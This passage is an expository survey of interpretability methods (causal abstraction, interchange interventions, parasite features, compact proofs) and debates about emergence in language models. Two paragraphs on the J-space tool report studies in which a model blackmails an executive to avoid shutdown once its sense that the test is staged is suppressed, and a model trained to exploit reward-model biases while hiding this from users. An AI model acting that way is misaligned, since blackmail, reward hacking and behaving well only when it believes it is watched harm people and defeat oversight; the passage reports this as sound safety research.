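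Another difficulty, Beckmann and Queloz argue, is that a language model handles its tasks with a mixture of mechanisms, from memorised phrases and crude rules of thumb to compact circuits that capture a general principle, and that learning the better ones does not remove the others. The useful question is therefore which mechanisms the model is using for a particular task, and it is a mistake to ask whether the model as a whole understands or merely matches patterns.

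For circuit research, this means that finding a mechanism on one prompt does not show that the model will use it on the next. Given the Spanish passage, for example, the model used the same fact about the language in different ways depending on the task. If two parallel mechanisms lead to the same answer, disabling one may change nothing, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant. Researchers therefore need to state which inputs a circuit explanation covers and test it on new ones.

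### Complete explanations or useful findings

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these difficulties. The more ambitious want to understand whole networks about as well as Nanda's group understood modular addition. Gao is one of them, and sparse models are an attempt to make this feasible. They argue mainly that partial understanding cannot show that something is absent. To be sure that a model has no hidden harmful goal, an inspector would need to know what all its important parts do.

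Nanda has moved towards the other camp. In late 2025, he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a concrete problem, measure progress on it and use the simplest method that works. Earlier that year, his team had tried using features from sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests. A linear probe, a formula that estimates one property directly from the activations, worked better. The team concluded that it should put less work into sparse autoencoders.

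The J-space tool has produced useful findings of the kind pragmatists want. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns of a plan to shut it down and could blackmail the executive responsible. It never does so. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space as the model read the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and related directions, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behaviour in the test therefore seems to have depended partly on representing the situation as staged. The researchers discovered this without a complete circuit for blackmail.

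Gurnee and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-space even when the user asked an ordinary arithmetic question, but never in a comparison model without the hidden aim. Seeing those words would give an inspector good reason to investigate. The inspector could conclude much less from finding nothing suspicious, because the tool misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and most of the variation in the model's activations lies outside the J-space.

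## How a higher-level description is tested against the network

Once researchers have found some features or a circuit, they usually want to summarise what the network does as a short procedure, such as "identify the animal, then recall how many legs it has". But many procedures give the same answers, as with "exclusive or". For example, a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, could add any two of them first and its outputs would be the same.

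The procedures do differ in what they compute along the way, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a test based on that difference.

### Swapping an intermediate sum

Suppose a researcher suspects that the network adds x and y first and stores the result in one group of activations. The researcher chooses a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). Under this hypothesis, the intermediate sum is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Replacing the base's intermediate sum with 9 and then adding the base's z gives 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

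The researcher then does the same thing to the network by activation patching, copying the suspected activations from the source run into the base run. If those activations play the role of x + y, the network should also output 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.

One successful swap proves little, and this pair of inputs happens to be a poor choice. Each number in the source is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so swapping in the sum of any two numbers gives 12. The source (2, 7, 6) also has an intermediate sum of 9, but it separates the possibilities:

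| What the copied activations store | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (2, 7, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 10 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines as the proportion of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the procedure's. If 900 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted answer, the score is 90%. The score needs a baseline because random answers on a yes/no task would match about half the time.

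The best description may also change from layer to layer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and compared five hypotheses at each layer. One hypothesis is that the model has not added any numbers by that layer, three are that it has added a particular pair, and the last is that it has added all three.

### The definition of causal abstraction

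A procedure H is a causal abstraction of a network L if interventions on the two have matching effects. In symbols:

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

Here τ translates the network's activations into the procedure's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the procedure. In the example, i copies the activations and ω(i) sets the intermediate sum to 9. We should get 12 whether we change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change and run the procedure.

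*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify which part of the network represents each variable of the procedure. A stricter version, called constructive abstraction, requires each variable to have its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. Neurons that correspond to nothing in the procedure go into a leftover group.

Real networks seldom satisfy the equation for every pair of inputs, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses interchange intervention accuracy to measure how closely a procedure approximates the network. The 2021 study's main experiment tested the language model BERT on deciding whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, when both contained words like "every", "no" and "not". BERT got 88% right, and swaps showed that it only partly followed a procedure that compares matching phrases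 and then combines the results. A simpler network got 46% right and had no such structure.

### Searching for the right direction

A network rarely keeps an intermediate sum in neurons of its own. Suppose that s stands for x + y, and that two neurons, A and B, store s and z in a mixed form:

A = s + 2z and B = 2s − z

The base input (1, 2, 3) gives A = 9 and B = 3, and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives A = 21 and B = 12. Suppose the rest of the network computes (3A + B)/5, which always equals s + z. Copying neuron A's value from the source gives an output of 13.2, and copying neuron B's value gives 7.8. Neither output is 12, although the network does use s.

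The swap works when it is applied to the right combination of the two neurons. The combination (A + 2B)/5 equals s, and (2A − B)/5 equals z. Setting s to its source value of 9 and leaving z at its base value of 3 makes both neurons 15, and the network outputs 12.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. It rotates the activations onto new axes, swaps the values along some of them, and rotates back. It adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the network's answers after swaps match the procedure's as often as possible. Researchers then measure the accuracy on pairs the search did not use.

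*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a successful test on a small network that had learned to detect whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For two diamonds and two smiling faces the answer is yes, because both pairs match. An obvious procedure is to check each pair for a match and then compare the two results. Researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for the two results, but they found variables corresponding to them after rotating the activations of a hidden layer.

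### If the map can be anything

A rotation is a fairly simple map between a network and a procedure, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a simple one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map's complexity, any procedure for a task can be matched to any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

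- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the procedure's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the inputs from their activations and substitute activations that produce whatever answer the procedure requires, regardless of how the network normally gets its answers.

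Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". The hypothesised procedure has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Replacing its value with the value from a sentence where the first person is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi".

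With a complex map, the swaps worked perfectly on models with random weights. They also worked, though less reliably, on the two smallest models after training, which never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained model has no procedure for choosing the right name, so the success must come from the map.

The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% from the start. The score for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability, as we would want from a measure of what the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument for linear maps. They call the problem a dilemma, because allowing only linear maps means assuming in advance how networks store information, while allowing any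 map makes a perfect score meaningless.

### Does the match carry over to new cases?

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard see the new theorem as a stronger version of this argument. They respond that a network implements a procedure only relative to a class of permitted maps. They are even willing to permit every map, because a map that passes the test gives researchers control over the network's output, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation.

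Some researchers think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. Suppose a model can tell whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two limits, and researchers find directions in its activations that it seems to use for the comparison. If the model has a general procedure for comparing numbers, it should use the same directions for prices in Turkish lira.

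An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. The complex map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that the search had not used. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable. A match should therefore count as an explanation only to the extent that it holds outside the data used to find it, although this leaves open how different the new inputs have to be.

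Linear maps are still a sensible place to start. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly, but Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case where researchers had found a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one working part.

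In one thought experiment, a language model has an extra neuron whose value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is male and +1 when it is female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Another number in the same layer controls the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive values producing "are". If this number is −0.5 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", their coordinates are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5).

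Suppose a search picks the axis halfway between these two directions, so that moving along it raises both numbers equally. Giving the man's sentence the woman's position on that axis adds 1 to each number, which makes them (0, 0.5) and changes the verb to "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, even though the neuron that registers gender is connected to nothing.

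Sutter and colleagues found a more realistic example in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. The model plausibly has a variable for carrying the one. If so, since 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, swapping the second sum's carry value into the first should make the model answer 81. The researchers could not find such a variable using rotations, but they could using a slightly more flexible linear map.

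Further checks suggest that the variable was spurious. The map had combined two perpendicular directions, one that distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one and another that shifts the answer by ten. Removing both reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The same carry direction could also be used to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which are unrelated to carrying.

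The small drop in accuracy is strong evidence but not proof, because a parallel mechanism may have taken over. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how neuroscientists addressed this problem in mice. When they briefly silenced one side of a brain area that plans movements, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the planning period. This suggested that either side could maintain the plan and restore the other. Researchers could similarly remove Llama's suspected carry variable together with its possible backups.

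Hu and colleagues argue that researchers who assign a role to a part of the network should predict which later quantities will change when they intervene on it and which will not. A real carry variable, for example, should matter much more for 27 + 64 than for 18 + 11. They also recommend treating the choice of neurons, directions or circuits as a hypothesis, and revisiting it if something else is more stable across models. These principles help researchers design experiments but don't specify how much evidence is enough.

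### Matching the steps as well as the answers

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that a mechanistic explanation should be about the model, refer to things that exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states also match the model's activations at each layer.

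All three ways of adding x, y and z are behaviourally faithful to an accurate adding network, but at most one may be explanatorily faithful. This distinction is useful, but the difficulty with maps remains, because someone has to decide what it means for "x + y = 9" to match a list of activations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a model's behaviour has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide up a network, and they read causal abstraction as a way for high-level and low-level descriptions to serve different purposes. Their view still doesn't require accepting every description that passes a swap test. The supposed carry variable in Llama would be a poor guide to how the model adds, whichever view is right.

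### Shorter proofs from better understanding

In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a model's performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried it on 151 tiny transformers that each read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

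One can prove how accurate such a model is by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. An explanation should make the proof shorter. Gross and colleagues found that the models pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 41 times as much as 37. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Using part of this explanation, the researchers could check a much smaller set of cases and assume the worst about everything they had not explained:

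| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation is not exactly true of the models.

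With this method, a mistaken explanation can make the proof longer or the guarantee weaker, but it cannot make the guarantee false. The method also measures compression directly and quantifies the effect of what the explanation leaves out.

Small unexplained effects mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they may all add up. With a cruder way of limiting these effects, one kind of proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003% instead of 63%. Limiting them gets harder as models get larger. The method also needs a precise definition of success, which is easy to write for finding the largest number but very hard for answering questions about Andrej Karpathy.

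### Comparing two models without explaining either

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the easier question of whether two models use the same procedure, whatever it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Researchers cannot check every network, so they use an approximation. They disturb parts of one of the two models that play no role in the task, which gives a variant that should still use the same procedure. Then they check whether the variant's activations are more similar to those of the model it came from or to those of the other model. They repeat this many times, making variants of each model. If the variants are always closer to the model they came from, the score is 0. If they are closer to it only half the time, the comparison does not distinguish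 the two models, and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure got high scores. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, and sorting procedures scored 0.01 when compared with counting procedures.

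They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that circuits were similar within each family but differed between the two. The scores were consistent with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a model with 160 million weights uses the same procedure as one with 2.8 billion, researchers can study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

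This would save a great deal of work, but so far the method depends on circuits that others have already found. Sun and Toneva used published circuits to identify which parts of each model they could safely disturb when making the variants. For a large model whose circuit nobody has found, someone would first have to find at least its rough outline.

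## Whether emergent properties need their own level

A procedure that passes a swap test is still a summary of numbers inside the network. People who call an ability or property "emergent" usually mean more than that. Some mean that an ability appeared without warning as models grew. Others mean that a few summary variables predict the system without its details, or that the whole has properties nobody could derive from the parts. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a model without the others being true.

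### The older debate

The physicist Philip Anderson framed this debate in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the rest of science from them. Large collections of particles have properties of their own, and he thought that studying those properties was as fundamental as studying particles.

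Philosophers later separated a weak version of this idea from a strong one. In 1997 Mark Bedau called a property weakly emergent if it can be derived from the parts and their rules, but only by simulating the system step by step. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, and often the only way to learn whether a starting pattern will die out is to run it. David Chalmers (2006) called a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it even in principle from complete knowledge of the parts. Bedau found strong emergence uncomfortably like magic, but Chalmers thought consciousness was the one clear case of it.

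Nothing that a language model writes is strongly emergent, because anyone with the weights, the prompt and the random numbers used to pick tokens can calculate the whole text. Someone who believed that a model was conscious could raise Chalmers's question again, but it would concern the model's experience, not its output. Weak emergence has the opposite problem, because it may include nearly everything a model writes. For most prompts, nobody knows how to predict the exact reply without running the model.

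Michael Levin rejects the distinction in his interview on organism.earth and treats emergence as a measure of an observer's surprise. His definition fits much of the talk about AI, including the term "emergent misalignment", which refers to widespread misbehavior that a model unexpectedly develops after narrow training. But it makes emergence depend partly on what people know. The clustering in Levin's sorting experiment would stop being emergent once a theorist proved that it had to happen, even though the program hadn't changed.

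Levin argues for higher levels because they are useful. For example, simple networks of genes show several kinds of learning, including the conditioning that Pavlov found in dogs. A chemist can explain each reaction, but Levin argues that researchers can do far more with such a network if they also treat it as something that learns. This is a version of the prediction test, which a description can pass whether or not anyone is surprised.

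### Sudden jumps and the scoring of tests

In AI research, "emergent" acquired a narrower meaning with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper added that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extending the trend from smaller models.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Overall prediction error fell smoothly with size, as scaling laws would suggest.

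Another example comes from a test in which models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion weights, had the same general design but did better than chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets a point only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

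| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A modest rise in per-token accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.90, more than triples the number of ten-token answers a model gets entirely right. A small test makes the jump look sharper. A model that gets each token right half the time gets about one answer in 1,000 entirely right, so on a test of 100 questions it will probably score zero and appear to have no ability. Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. With two options, a model gets no credit for giving the right one a probability of 49% and full credit for 51%.

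Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the answers of four GPT-3 models to two kinds of arithmetic problem. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps in performance with model size became smooth curves. When they used more questions, even the smallest model beat chance on the original all-or-nothing score. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple choice. They also created jumps in image networks by choosing a suitable measure, though they knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such networks.

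Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". This claim goes further than his experiments, which concern the shape of performance curves. A network can undergo an important internal change while its performance curve stays smooth, or produce a jagged curve without anything new happening inside it.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the correct answers while their scores stayed close to chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps in performance. Berti and colleagues agree, noting that some tasks, including transliteration and modular arithmetic, still showed jumps when partly correct answers earned credit.

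Berti and colleagues also doubt that counting wrong tokens is a good way to measure arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. The complaint is fair, but the choice of measure depends on its purpose. People deciding when a model is reliable enough to use want the proportion of correct sums, but to forecast when that will happen, they want a measure that changes steadily beforehand.

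The formula is also less useful for forecasting than the table suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that mistakes are not independent. If a model that gets 80% of its tokens right made all its mistakes in the same answers, it would complete 80% of the answers instead of 11%.

### Thresholds, random seeds and attention

Later researchers found abrupt changes that do not come from all-or-nothing scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same text and compared their test results with their pretraining loss instead of their size. On four benchmarks of exam questions and maths word problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Past that threshold, performance climbed gradually rather than jumping. For the exam questions, the researchers also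 measured the probability models gave the correct option, and found the same threshold. A third measure, the Brier score, began to improve before the threshold, although Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always mean a better grasp of the task.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to that text and tokenization. Even within one family of models, loss does not fully determine abilities. According to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), Pythia models of the same size ended up with similar losses but very different abilities, depending on their random initial weights.

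Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this randomness directly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Every training run begins with a seed, a number that determines its random choices. The researchers trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models mostly succeeding and others mostly failing.

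A gradual rise in the chance that a training run succeeds can produce a jump in scores. Suppose that failed runs score 5% and successful ones 95%, and that the chance of success rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% as models grow. The average score rises steadily, from 23% to 41%, 59% and 77%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 95%. Researchers who train only one model of each size, usually because of cost, could see either a smooth line or a jump. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters of runs when they replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

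They found something similar in a language model with half a billion weights, after resetting its final layers 80 times and retraining it on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored about zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The failed copies had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The emergent ability was therefore largely the ability to follow a format, which is less impressive than readers might expect from the benchmark's name.

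Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the network. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size and copies saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. In one of the largest models, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then quickly rose to about 0.6. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did.

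Each attention step runs several separate calculations, called heads, in parallel. When the model learned the copying task, one head had begun to attend to the previous token and another to the matching place earlier in the list. Copying such attention patterns from the newer version of a model into the version saved just before the jump restored most of the missing performance.

They then trained transformers on artificial puzzles where they knew which positions mattered. Progress stalled for long periods, apparently while the network learned which positions to attend to. When the researchers biased attention towards the right positions, the delay disappeared. More heads also helped, perhaps because each one is another chance to find the pattern. This work used small models and simple tasks, so it may not explain how a frontier chatbot acquires a complicated skill.

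Combined results from many models can hide such jumps. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of thousands of models from a public leaderboard, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Individual models could still improve in jumps, since models with different designs and training data may jump at different points. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are and cannot yet say whether new forecasting methods will help.

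None of this calls for a new level of explanation. The formula p¹⁰ explains a jump in terms of single-token accuracy, and the attention patterns explain one in terms of a circuit. A jump may be important to a developer or a regulator without requiring a new vocabulary.

### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to return the word "emergence" to its meaning in the study of complex systems. Tracking water molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics predicts how water flows using only bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. This counts as emergence whether or not anything changes suddenly.

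The bulk quantities screen off the molecules, which means that once we know the former, knowing the latter adds nothing important to the prediction. Krakauer and colleagues think a claim of emergence needs at least this. They contrast it with a computer program that works only when someone adds the last missing piece. The program's performance jumps, but there is no new and simpler way to describe it. The copying ability in the Pythia models may have appeared for a similar reason, when the last of the necessary attention patterns formed.

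They list five conditions and expect an emergent system to meet at least some of them:

- **Scaling:** adding more of the same components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly to a new organisation as some quantity varies, as water does when it freezes.
- **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them.
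- **Novel bases:** the system discovers a small "alphabet" of elements for encoding regularities.
- **Generalisation:** what the system acquires from one task helps it with different tasks.

The second condition is harder to apply to language models than the usual comparison with freezing water suggests. Temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model can mean billions of weights that training adjusts separately, a huge amount of text, or both.

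A related distinction is between "knowledge-out" and "knowledge-in" systems. In knowledge-out systems, many simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules and together produce complicated behaviour. For example, a quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed its atoms to do that. In knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, the complexity comes partly from a rich environment. Training puts detailed knowledge into a language model by adjusting every weight. Good performance alone is therefore weak evidence of emergence, because the model may just contain an elaborate solution that training built piece by piece.

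Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent properties. Evolution shaped every bird, but a few rules about separation, alignment and staying together describe how a flock avoids obstacles. Krakauer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to identify both the local mechanism and the coarse-grained property, and to show that the property predicts behaviour without reference to the mechanism.

They conclude that the evidence for language models is provocative but incomplete. Jumps in ability are inconclusive without evidence of internal reorganisation. Abilities that nobody trained for may depend on memorised examples or shortcuts, and it is hard to judge which abilities are unexpected when nobody has examined all the training text. They consider internal models of the world the most promising evidence, though not conclusive. They also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence,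 which they define as using a few compact ideas to solve many different problems. By this definition, a calculator is not intelligent even though it has many abilities.

The strongest candidate for emergence in this sense may be a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. It represents the numbers using five frequencies, and a description of its computation in terms of rotation comes close to screening off the individual weights. Nobody has a comparable description of how a chatbot writes an essay.

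Krakauer and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. Suppose two networks have identical weights, one through training and the other by coincidence. Any summary that predicts one will predict the other equally well. A network's history is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence, but it cannot determine whether a summary works.

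### Othello-GPT

The board game Othello is a test case. Players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current board, which can be worked out from a list of past moves but isn't shown in it.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists with legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could use probes to read the positions of the discs from the model's activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit it. This suggests that the model had built and was using an internal summary of the game.

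At first, only nonlinear probes worked well, partly because researchers had labeled each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe can read the board when the squares are labeled this way.

Krakauer and colleagues accept Othello-GPT as a possible case of emergence through compression but say there was only weak evidence that the internal board causes the model's predictions. This seems too cautious, because Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, edited the internal board along directions found by linear probes and reported nearly perfect control, with the model predicting only moves that were legal in the edited position.

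Their other objection is that the internal board may be less compact than it looks. Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT found evidence of many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, and called this a "bag of heuristics". One such rule might be that if the square next to the latest move is empty, no disc in that direction has changed colour. They could not exclude that the model also contains a single elegant procedure. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer model, which fits the idea that many shallow rules compute much of the board.

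An eight-layer transformer cannot replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time within a forward pass, so many rules working in parallel may be close to the best it can do. How the model computes the board state is also a separate question from how it uses that state afterwards. Temperature is a good summary of a gas even though it arises from countless disordered collisions. Similarly, if later layers depend only on the board state, that state can be enough to predict what they do without the list of moves, however messily the earlier layers computed it. But the messy rules count against describing the whole computation as one short procedure.

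Othello players can reach the same position by different orders of moves, so we can test whether the board screens off the order. If the board is a complete summary, the model should predict the same legal moves after each order. Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024. A model trained on randomly generated games came close to passing, whereas one trained on championship games did much worse. So "the model knows the board" may describe one Othello model very well and another poorly, even if both usually make legal moves.

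### Measuring whether the coarse description is better

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed in 2013 that a coarse description of a system can sometimes capture more about causes than a detailed one. Their measure, effective information, is how much the system's next state would reveal about its current state if an experimenter put the system into each of its possible states equally often. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

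Consider a system with four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves at random to A, B or C, with equal probability. From D, it always stays at D. If we start it in each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally common, which gives 2 bits of variety. But some of this variety is chance. A random choice among three states has log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of randomness, and this happens in three cases out of four:

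Effective information = 2 − (¾ × 1.58) = 0.81 bits

Merging A, B and C into one state leaves a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. There is 1 bit of variety and no randomness, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase in effective information causal emergence.

A forward pass involves no chance, but merging states can still increase the measure. Suppose that A, B and C always lead to A, and D always leads to itself. The next state is A three-quarters of the time and D one-quarter, which again gives 0.81 bits, and merging A, B and C again gives 1 bit. This is a little like a chatbot giving the same refusal to many differently worded requests.

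Critics object that the two calculations use different experiments, because we choose D a quarter of the time in the detailed one and half the time in the merged one. If we use the original four states but choose D half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the detailed description also gives exactly 1 bit. The increase therefore comes from how the experimenter distributes the interventions. In 2022 the philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee made the related criticism that the equal weighting of states has nothing to do with the system under study.

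The objection undermines the claim that merging states creates extra causal power, but not the more modest claim that the two-state description is worth using. That description is shorter, and it predicts perfectly which of the two states comes next. The compression and prediction tests already cover both advantages, so no new measure is needed.

Applications to neural networks are at an early stage. In 2020, Hoel and two colleagues measured effective information between the layers of small networks. In 2024, Hang Chen and colleagues proposed a related measure for language models, which compares how information passes between layers at the scale of single tokens and of whole sequences. A change in such a measure can be a sign that something in the model has changed, but it doesn't identify the variables that would explain a particular answer. Finding them by trying every possible grouping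 of states is infeasible, because four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten in 115,975, and a language model's activations can take vastly more than ten states.

### Are higher-level causes redundant?

A useful summary might still have no effects of its own. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed this worry about minds and brains, and his argument carries over easily to language models. Take the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a paper because it recognised Andrej Karpathy's name. The argument has four premises:

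- The model cannot differ in whether it recognises the name without differing in its activations.
- The activations at one layer, together with the weights and the fixed operations, are enough to determine what comes next.
- Recognition is not identical to any one pattern of activations, because different patterns could amount to recognising the name.
- An event does not have two complete causes, except in unusual cases, such as two fatal bullets striking the same victim at once.

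If the activations are already a complete cause, recognition seems to contribute nothing further. Kim concluded that mental properties must either reduce to physical ones or have no effects. His premise that the lower-level causes are complete is debatable for brains but almost undeniable for a computer program.

This conclusion is also a problem for the view that language models are "just arithmetic", though people who hold that view might welcome it. A model's activations are numbers that depend on voltages in a chip, which depend on electrons. If a complete lower-level cause makes a higher-level one redundant, matrix multiplication is redundant too. The philosopher Ned Block raised this difficulty in 2003, pointing out that if there is no lowest level, every cause might be redundant.

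Kim answered that a whole can have powers that its parts lack. A ten-kilogram table can break a glass that no single atom of the table could break. He thought the problem arose only between two descriptions of the same thing, such as a mental state and the brain state that realises it. Yet numbers in a program and voltages in a chip also look like two descriptions of the same thing, so his answer does not obviously show that the arithmetic has causal powers of its own.

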